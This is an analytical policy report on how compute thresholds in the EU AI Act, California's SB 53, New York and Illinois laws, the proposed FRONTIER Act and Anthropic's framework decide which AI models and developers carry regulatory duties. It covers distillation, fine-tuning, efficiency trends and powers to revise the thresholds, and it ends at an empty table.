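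For a distilled model, the Commission excludes the computation that trained the larger "teacher" model but counts any computation the teacher uses to generate private training data for the smaller "student". A student can therefore acquire much of what a model trained with 10^26 operations learned while its own total stays below 10^25.

The Commission may have another way to cover such a student. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model distilled from a provider's own systemic-risk model might therefore have the same status as the original, regardless of its own compute total. The guidelines don't state this explicitly, and the argument would not apply to a student that another company trained.

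SB 53 counts compute used to modify a "preceding foundation model", but a distilled student model with new parameters is hardly a modification of its teacher. New York no longer has its separate rule for distilled models.

### A model that crosses the line only after reinforcement learning

Suppose firm A uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

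In the EU, the reinforcement learning does not change the model's classification, because pre-training alone uses seven times the threshold. Firm A therefore has to notify the Commission when it plans the run. If it already plans to add the reinforcement learning, it should report the full 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under California's SB 53, the model is a frontier model and firm A is a frontier developer because the law counts reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. With pre-training alone, the model would be 30% below the threshold. Firm A became a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training if it planned both stages from the start, or when it began reinforcement learning if it decided on that stage later. The same will apply under New York's law from January 2027 if firm A develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state. In both states, firm A's revenue then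 determines whether it has the heavier duties.

Under Executive Order 14110, it would have been less clear whether the same amount of compute met the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order did not specify how to treat fine-tuning, and it did not mention reinforcement learning either.

Even under SB 53, firm A's status depends on whether it counts the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. If the model learned from every attempt, generation accounts for two of every eight operations in that stage, or 1 × 10^25. Leaving those out would bring firm A's total to exactly 10^26, and the law covers only models above that.

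### A second firm fine-tunes the model

Firm B now obtains the model's weights and spends 2 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, which brings the cumulative total to 1.3 × 10^26.

The Commission does not want every company that adapts a model to take on a provider's duties. Under its indicative criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

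A third of 1.1 × 10^26 is about 3.7 × 10^25. Firm B used less, so it does not become a provider.

That result depends on firm B knowing how much compute firm A used. If firm B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold that applies to the original model. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Firm B used six times that amount, so it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and protect it from attack.

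The fallback protects against companies modifying powerful models they don't understand, but it makes firm B's duties depend on what firm A discloses. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities covers computational resources, while what they give to companies building on their models covers matters such as intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. Firm B might therefore have to estimate the original model's training compute itself, though it would only need to establish that the figure was at least 6 × 10^25 operations.

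Control of the weights can matter too. If firm B had fine-tuned the model through firm A's online service without holding the weights, the Commission might regard firm A as the one that modified it.

The state laws have no one-third rule. California's and New York's definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The modified model is a frontier model because its compute total includes the original run. But firm B itself has used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so the natural reading is that it is not a frontier developer.

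Firm A remains a frontier developer, but it did not make the fine-tuned version. If firm B's fine-tuning removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability, it is unclear who would have to publish a transparency report about the change.

The gap would be wider if firm A had stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations and firm B had added 2 × 10^25. The finished model would be above 10^26, but neither firm would have used that much compute. Under California's law, it could then be a frontier model with no frontier developer. New York's law partly addresses this because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover two firms that planned the work together.

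Illinois' shorter definition doesn't expressly tie the computing power to the person, so it is easier to argue that firm B is covered there. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026 under Representative Obernolte's name, uses similar wording. It keeps the June discussion draft's odd definition of a "substantial modification" but would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for which modifications qualify.

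According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the vetoed SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Firm B would not have met this test, but the rule would have made its position clear.

### Four ways to get more from less training

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold, and propose a fix for each. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force and before SB 53 or the Commission's guidelines existed. Legislators and officials have since addressed some of their concerns.

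A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and call any further training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They derive the 15% figure from a scaling law, under which about 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so nearly everyone who adapts a model would stay below the 15% limit.

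The 15% figure comes from data on pre-training, and its proponents acknowledge that some methods improve performance greatly with 1% or less of the original compute. SB 53 is stricter because it counts all the fine-tuning a developer applies. Firm B's fine-tuning used 18% of the original compute, so it would count toward the total under the 15% rule, but it is well below the Commission's one-third threshold for determining who becomes responsible.

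**Model reuse** includes distillation and related methods in which one trained model is used to train another. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They suggest covering any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for model reuse, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The tenfold figure is an upper estimate. Some of the evidence for it is about how much smaller a student model is than its teacher, and a smaller student may also be weaker. In the charted experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The rule based on the teacher is the better fix because it doesn't depend on estimating that reduction correctly.

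**Model expansion** means adding new parameters to a trained model and training it further, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20% to 76% and propose halving the thresholds for such models, to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. Many of the experiments they cite used models that are tiny by current standards, so the saving for a frontier model is uncertain. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute toward the total, and SB 53's phrase "other material modifications" probably has the same effect.

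**Inference** is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer can get better results without more training by having the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation per request can substitute for about 100 times more training. The possible substitution is larger for mathematics and coding. They propose converting the extra inference into equivalent training and adding it to the total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would count as one trained with about 10^26 if it used 10^14 operations per request instead of the roughly 10^11 it normally needs.

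They argue that heavy inference may be an unattractive way to avoid a threshold because it makes every request more expensive. They also argue that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models to find the few that people run this way.

Adjusting the threshold for each technique would lose much of the simplicity that makes compute an attractive test. A developer would have to agree with the regulator about which methods it had used and how much compute each one saved, and the savings will change as the methods improve.

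### Why use of the model doesn't count

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's voluntary approach sets obligations based on inference. The state laws don't either. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later changes to the model, and answering a user's question does not change the model.

Whether computation counts depends on its purpose, even when the calculations are identical. The Commission counts the computation a model uses to generate an answer as private training data, but not the computation it uses to generate the same answer for a customer.

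There are practical reasons for leaving use out of the count. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, but the compute used for a request depends on who runs the model and how much work they have it do. The same model might answer one question in a second and take hours on another. A total across all requests would be no better because it would mostly reflect how popular the model is. If the weights are openly released, the developer can't know that total.

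A drawback of the exclusion is that a model's legal status stays the same when someone finds a way to make it much more capable. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for a model below 10^26 operations.

### Who checks the figure

In every jurisdiction, the developer makes the first estimate of compute. EU providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. That margin is generous near a threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 might really have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Firm A's total is only 10% above the American threshold, so an error of that size could change whether it is over the threshold, and SB 53 states no margin of error.

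Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore question a provider's compute figure, but it first needs reason to suspect that the figure is wrong or that a notification is missing.

The states depend even more on developers' honesty. A firm that puts its own total at 9.8 × 10^25 is not a frontier developer by its own account and has nothing to file. New York will require a disclosure statement containing whatever information the state's new office requires, according to the section reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office could presumably ask for compute figures, but only large frontier developers have to file. The audits in the U.S. House of Representatives bill have the same limit. They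 would test whether a large frontier developer follows its own safety framework, so they would miss a company that had wrongly concluded that it was not covered.

In an April 2026 survey of ways to monitor hardware, Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute. Cloud companies' billing records are the most usable source today, but each company's records cover only its own customers. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

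Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that record floating-point operations, but these were designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them easy for a determined developer to manipulate. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to rely on. Even a perfect meter would record only the number of operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to decide which operations went into making the model.

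## How well the numbers still pick out the most capable models

An accurate count of operations helps a regulator only if it separates the most capable models from the rest. Two trends make a fixed threshold worse at this. Developers use more training compute every year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are far behind the best. Developers also find ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a new model can match an older, larger one and stay below the threshold. A regulator could raise the threshold to exclude the weaker models or lower it to include the more efficient ones, but can't do both at once.

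### The growing number of models above the thresholds

In June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the next highest estimate, at 6.4 × 10^25.

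Epoch AI rates nine of these 33 compute estimates as high-precision, including Grok-3's, and ten as speculative, including Claude Opus 4's. When a developer had published too little information, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

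Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then estimates how many other models developers will release and how much less compute they will use than the largest run, assuming that compute is spread across models roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, with a few models near the top and many far below.

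In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Two other scenarios represent plausible extremes:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch AI's charts also show an 80% confidence interval around each scenario, reflecting uncertainty about hardware, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. The counts include only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a new record, and all versions built on one training run count as a single model. The total number of models above 10^26 will therefore be higher, especially once the largest models are trained with far more compute than that.

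Developers haven't disclosed the training compute of most closed models they released in 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast is holding. There was some reason to doubt it in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 reinforced claims that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, but it concludes that the race to build very large models isn't over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year for the models that use the most.

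In all three of the forecast's scenarios, the largest training runs are well past 10^26 after 2028. Epoch AI expects the average notable model to use that much compute by 2030, at which point a 10^26 threshold would no longer identify the frontier.

### The same ability from less compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. A single benchmark can't show this over several years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

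C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

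The range around that estimate is 1 (no gain) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, gives a still higher figure. It fits a line through the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that efficiency rose 16-fold to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" progress reduces the compute a later developer needs to match a level someone else has already reached, so it is the kind that matters for models below a threshold. An influential 2024 estimate of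 about threefold a year covered 2012 to 2023 and left out most of what developers do after pre-training. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

The higher figures could still be overestimates. Developers may tune newer models to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so scores may rise faster than real ability. Newer models also tend to reason for longer before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

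The gain also seems to depend on the size of the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for a run of only 10^16 operations. The paper attributes 72% of the measured progress at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older kind of network to the transformer design that language models now use. A steady annual rate is therefore a simplification, and it is less reliable for smaller training runs.

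With that caution, the arithmetic shows what each rate would mean for the American threshold. Suppose that an ability required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. After three years at a constant annual gain g, it would require 10^26 / g^3:

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Operations needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^25 |
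| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's range | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | High end of MIRI's range | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. The 60-fold rate would let a developer match a 10^26 model with less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 took in 2020, and there is no evidence that these rates hold for such small runs. But even at the threefold rate, the compute needed to match that model falls below both the European and American thresholds. At the sixfold rate, the cost of matching it falls from about $70 million at 2024 prices to about $320,000, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

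### Models on the wrong side of the line

Putting the capability scores next to Epoch AI's compute estimates shows errors in both directions:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

GPT-4 is above the European threshold, but it scores more than one unit below GPT-5. Ho and colleagues measured frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, so this gap is nearly two years of progress. o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering, is probably below both thresholds, yet it scores higher than Claude Opus 4 and is about four months behind GPT-5.

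The o4-mini case is striking but not conclusive, because Epoch AI inferred the model's low compute from its small size, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where models like it do best. The EU's counting rules could also raise its compute total if OpenAI trained it on private data that a larger model generated. Even so, a regulator trying to cover the most capable models of 2025 would have wanted to include o4-mini, and a plain compute threshold would probably have missed it.

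### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

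Hooker also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scale often has irregular effects on practical tasks, although code generation has been fairly predictable, and many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. Legislators therefore can't say what new danger begins at 10^26 operations. She cites the threshold for biological models in Biden's order as an example of a misplaced one. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold but didn't appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models.

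Hooker also objected that the thresholds covered almost no models then in use, even though existing models were already causing harm. For example, larger models are more likely to memorise and leak private data, a problem that occurs far below 10^25 operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, warns that focusing on future models could divert resources from present risks. Cohere develops models, so it has a stake in which ones the law covers.

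The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. That is true for models near a threshold, but the effect on other models is probably small, because compute is expensive and developers would try to use less of it even without a legal threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this but say that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because a law can use both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the filter places a low burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so once or twice a year. Commentary in Transformer argues that the leading language models have consistently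 been those trained with the most compute.

Evidence since 2025 supports Hooker's main point better than her examples did. She mostly compared parameter counts, which are a poor guide to training compute. The newer efficiency estimates deal with compute directly, and even the cautious ones imply that a fixed compute threshold soon stops corresponding to a fixed level of capability.

By mid-2025, 33 models had probably crossed the European threshold, so her complaint that the thresholds cover almost nothing is out of date, at least in Europe. Compute also still affects capability. The American threshold is ten times the European one, and in the formula that Ho and colleagues use, ten times more compute with the same training methods adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability. That is equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier.

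Transformer's claim has held up less well. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, which has the highest compute estimate of any OpenAI model on Epoch AI's list, scored below the much smaller o1-mini.

The claim is still plausible in a narrower form, in which a new ability usually appears first in a model above the threshold and reaches smaller models later. o3, which was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, scored slightly higher than o4-mini. OpenAI made both, so a threshold that covered o3 would at least have led a regulator to the right company.

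How much warning a compute threshold gives depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025, a developer could match it with less than 10^26 after about 17 months if efficiency triples each year, or about 10 months if it increases sixfold. By this estimate, a model as capable as Grok-3 could already fall outside the American laws. A threshold that gives about a year's warning is still worth having if someone uses that time to test the covered model and prepare for equally capable models that need less compute. Ansari, writing in September 2026, likewise considers compute thresholds a useful pre-screen but not a way to govern models after training.

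The defenders' claim that a fixed threshold imposes little burden will become less true over time, as the threshold covers more models that are not at the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a total of 235 notable models have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 notable models released that year have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

### Replacing or moving the number

The simplest change is to raise the threshold, but this would reduce the number of models covered only temporarily. In Epoch AI's median forecast, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and still number more than 100 by 2030. A higher threshold would also miss more small, efficient models than the present one does.

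Lowering the threshold would cover more models that are not at the frontier. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain since October 2023, the American threshold would now have to be 4.6 × 10^23 operations. At least 324 models were already above 10^23 in the spring of 2025, most of them far from the frontier.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) describes the same trade-off. A threshold above the frontier leaves officials waiting for abilities that are hard to predict, one at the frontier may come after dangerous abilities have appeared, and one below it may burden harmless models. The paper gives 10^26 as an example of a threshold above the frontier, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed that figure a month earlier.

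Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts a model's compute for the efficiency of its training methods. This would in principle correct for the second trend, but a regulator would need to know how fast efficiency improves, and estimates from different Llama generations range from fourfold to twentyfold a year. After two years, the adjustment could be anywhere from 16-fold to 400-fold, which is too wide a range for deciding who has legal duties.

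A relative threshold moves with the frontier, so its workload grows more slowly. One version would cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. But a developer can't work out that threshold from its own records. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known run before Grok-3 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3's release would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A developer that had planned a run of 10^25 FLOP in January 2025 would have been covered at the start of training and exempt by the end. If xAI had kept its run secret, nobody else would have known that the threshold had changed.

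Hooker proposes that regulators instead examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises as people earn more. Her approach would guarantee the new safety institutes a steady amount of work, but the number of models they examine would depend on which ones are ranked. The top tenth of the 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP is 32 models, while the top tenth of the 156 that Epoch AI considers notable is 16.

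A relative test can also use capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This would include o4-mini, whatever its compute, and exclude GPT-4. Borderline cases depend on how a year is measured. If a year is a gap of 0.55 units, the cutoff when GPT-5 led was 2.10, and GPT-4.5 fell 0.01 short. If the cutoff is instead the score of the best model a year earlier, the leading candidate among the models Ho and colleagues list is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81, and GPT-4.5 is well above it.

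All relative tests also release older models from regulation as newer ones overtake them. This makes sense for duties meant to uncover unknown dangers, since people have had time to study the older models. It makes less sense for duties such as protecting a model from theft, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still help just as much after a better one appears.

A fixed capability test measures directly whether a model can do something dangerous. But Ho and colleagues point out that scores often depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it may use for each answer, so two honest testers can get different results. A general score can also hide strengths and weaknesses in particular skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better at coding than its overall score predicts, and several Claude models do worse on a test of recognising places in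 images. A regulator would therefore need a separate test for each danger it worries about, such as cyberattacks.

Such tests take time and skilled staff, so a regulator would still need a quick and simple way to choose which models to test. Compute can do this for the largest models. Public benchmark scores are a possible second trigger for models below the threshold. Epoch AI already looks for undisclosed large training runs by searching leaderboards for models that score as well as known large ones. A regulator could use the same search to find capable models with small training runs, but only after their developers had released them.

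## Powers to change the thresholds and the 2026 proposals for different tests

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation. The American state laws set their threshold of 10^26 in statute, and California's legislature removed a clause that would have let an official revise who the law covers. In 2026, members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic proposed different tests that base a company's duties partly on its spending on AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 appears to use no compute threshold.

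### Who can change each number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under a power the law itself grants. It can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

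Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

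A delegated act is faster than amending the Act, but the Commission does not seem to have used one to change the threshold. Article 51 still set it at 10^25 in July 2026, and no draft delegated act appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest public sign of preparation is a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission may see little urgency because it can already designate a capable model below the threshold and accept a rebuttal for a weak one above it.

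The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General a similar power, letting them update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law could keep up with new technology, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. The September amendments removed this power. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature an annual report recommending any changes to the law's scope, according to the California State Assembly.

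SB 53 requires the department to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts its own definition, the department's recommendations must align with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

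The first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026. The threshold stays at 10^26, whatever the report recommends, until legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it.

LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, had warned of this kind of outcome in its comments on the draft California Report. It wrote that without "key champions", California's legislators would probably leave updating mechanisms out of their AI laws. LawAI expected any threshold to need correction, because officials might learn that the covered models are harmless, or more efficient training methods might put dangerous models below the threshold, or both. SB 53 does have an updating mechanism, but it is only advisory.

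New York and Illinois also wrote the thresholds into their statutes, so changing them takes a new act unless another provision delegates that power. New York's new office can decide what a disclosure statement must contain, but it is unclear whether it can change the definitions. Illinois enacted a different bill from HB 4705, which would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a frontier model.

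Even an agency with full power to revise the threshold might struggle to set it well. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a model-based test to be difficult to update. They point out that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as from the model itself. A better training-compute threshold would still not account for that software or computing power.

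### The FRONTIER Act's spending tests

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act.

The bill keeps the state laws' definition of a frontier model almost unchanged. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives prints the threshold as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260 operations, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* has the intended 10^26. The main change is in how the bill divides developers into tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

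- A **frontier developer** has trained a model above 10^26 operations or begun to train one. There is no money test. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report critical safety incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
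- A **very large frontier developer** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also retain a government-licensed organisation that continually assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

The money tests include affiliates, though the bill keeps the June draft's faulty definition, which leaves out direct control.

The spending test is broader than the one in New York's original RAISE Act, which counted only computation for training frontier models. It covers whatever a company pays for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, so researchers' salaries and safety work should count too. Spending counts regardless of its accounting treatment, so a developer can't lower its total by recording chips as a long-term asset. Some costs will be hard to divide between development and other uses, such as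 the cost of a data centre used both to train new models and to answer customers' questions.

Under California's revenue test, a laboratory with rich investors but few sales has only the basic duties. The new test addresses this gap. The June draft's revenue floor could have exempted such a laboratory altogether.

The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap in two ways. It drops the revenue floor, so the basic duties apply to every frontier developer. For the heavier duties, it lowers the revenue condition from $500 million in one year to $50 million over three years and relies mainly on spending. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $600 million a year on AI would have $60 million in revenue and $1.8 billion in spending after three years. The bill would then treat it as a large frontier developer, though its annual revenue is 4% of California's threshold.

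But a developer has to meet both financial conditions, so a laboratory with no revenue never becomes a large frontier developer, however much it spends. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, so the laboratory would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If it used its models only internally, it would not have to publish transparency reports, because the bill requires them only when a developer makes a model available to others. The remaining gap matters because laboratories with no product are the most likely to keep their models inside the company.

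The bill also gives lighter duties to some companies that California puts in its top tier. For example, a corporation with $10 billion in annual revenue from other businesses might train one model above 10^26 operations and spend $600 million on AI over three years. It would have the heavier duties under SB 53 but only the basic ones under the bill. This change makes sense if the aim is to find the companies most committed to frontier development, because revenue from other businesses is a poor measure of a corporation's AI work.

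The bill also covers fast-growing companies sooner than California's calendar-year test does, because developers recalculate their 36-month totals on the first day of every month. Once a developer qualifies as large, it has 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after the law's enactment if that is later.

### A power that only raises the thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 3(f) would let this official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

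The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. Any change would go through the usual public comment procedure, take effect at least 180 days after the final version is published, and apply only to later obligations.

The bill's instructions for setting the thresholds can conflict with this limit. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, meeting this instruction would require a threshold below 10^26. The Under Secretary could then conclude that the law was missing dangerous models but have no power to include them.

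The limit helps answer one objection. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter article from shortly after the bill's introduction, describes an early analysis that called the bill awful because the regulator could move the thresholds, apparently to the harm of open models. Since the thresholds can only rise, the official could use this power to release developers from duties but not to bring smaller ones in. The official could still widen coverage in a more limited way, through the criteria for which modifications add compute to a model's total.

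The EU can use its power to widen or narrow coverage, and California's Department of Technology can recommend either. The power in the FRONTIER Act can only exempt weaker models, so it is mostly up to Congress to correct the more serious error of missing a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's June framework

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to developers that meet both of two conditions:

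- They develop AI models that require more than 10^25 operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's framework keeps much of California's SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the general definition of catastrophic risk. Its $500 million revenue threshold also matches California's, but it would count only revenue from AI. A developer could also qualify through high spending instead of revenue, so the framework would cover some laboratories with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier.

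The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's. Anthropic says it based its thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train potentially dangerous models, but the scope provisions give no calculation for 10^25 and do not mention the EU. The lower number would add few companies, since a developer that meets the money test will usually have trained a model above 10^26 already. It would mainly apply the duties to more of the large developers' models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* expects the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

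Unlike the state laws, the framework has no basic tier. A developer that fails the money test has no duties under it, even if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The table uses five hypothetical developers to show how much the choice of financial test matters. It assumes that each one's revenue and spending stay constant for three years, and that all of its AI spending counts as research and development.

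| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
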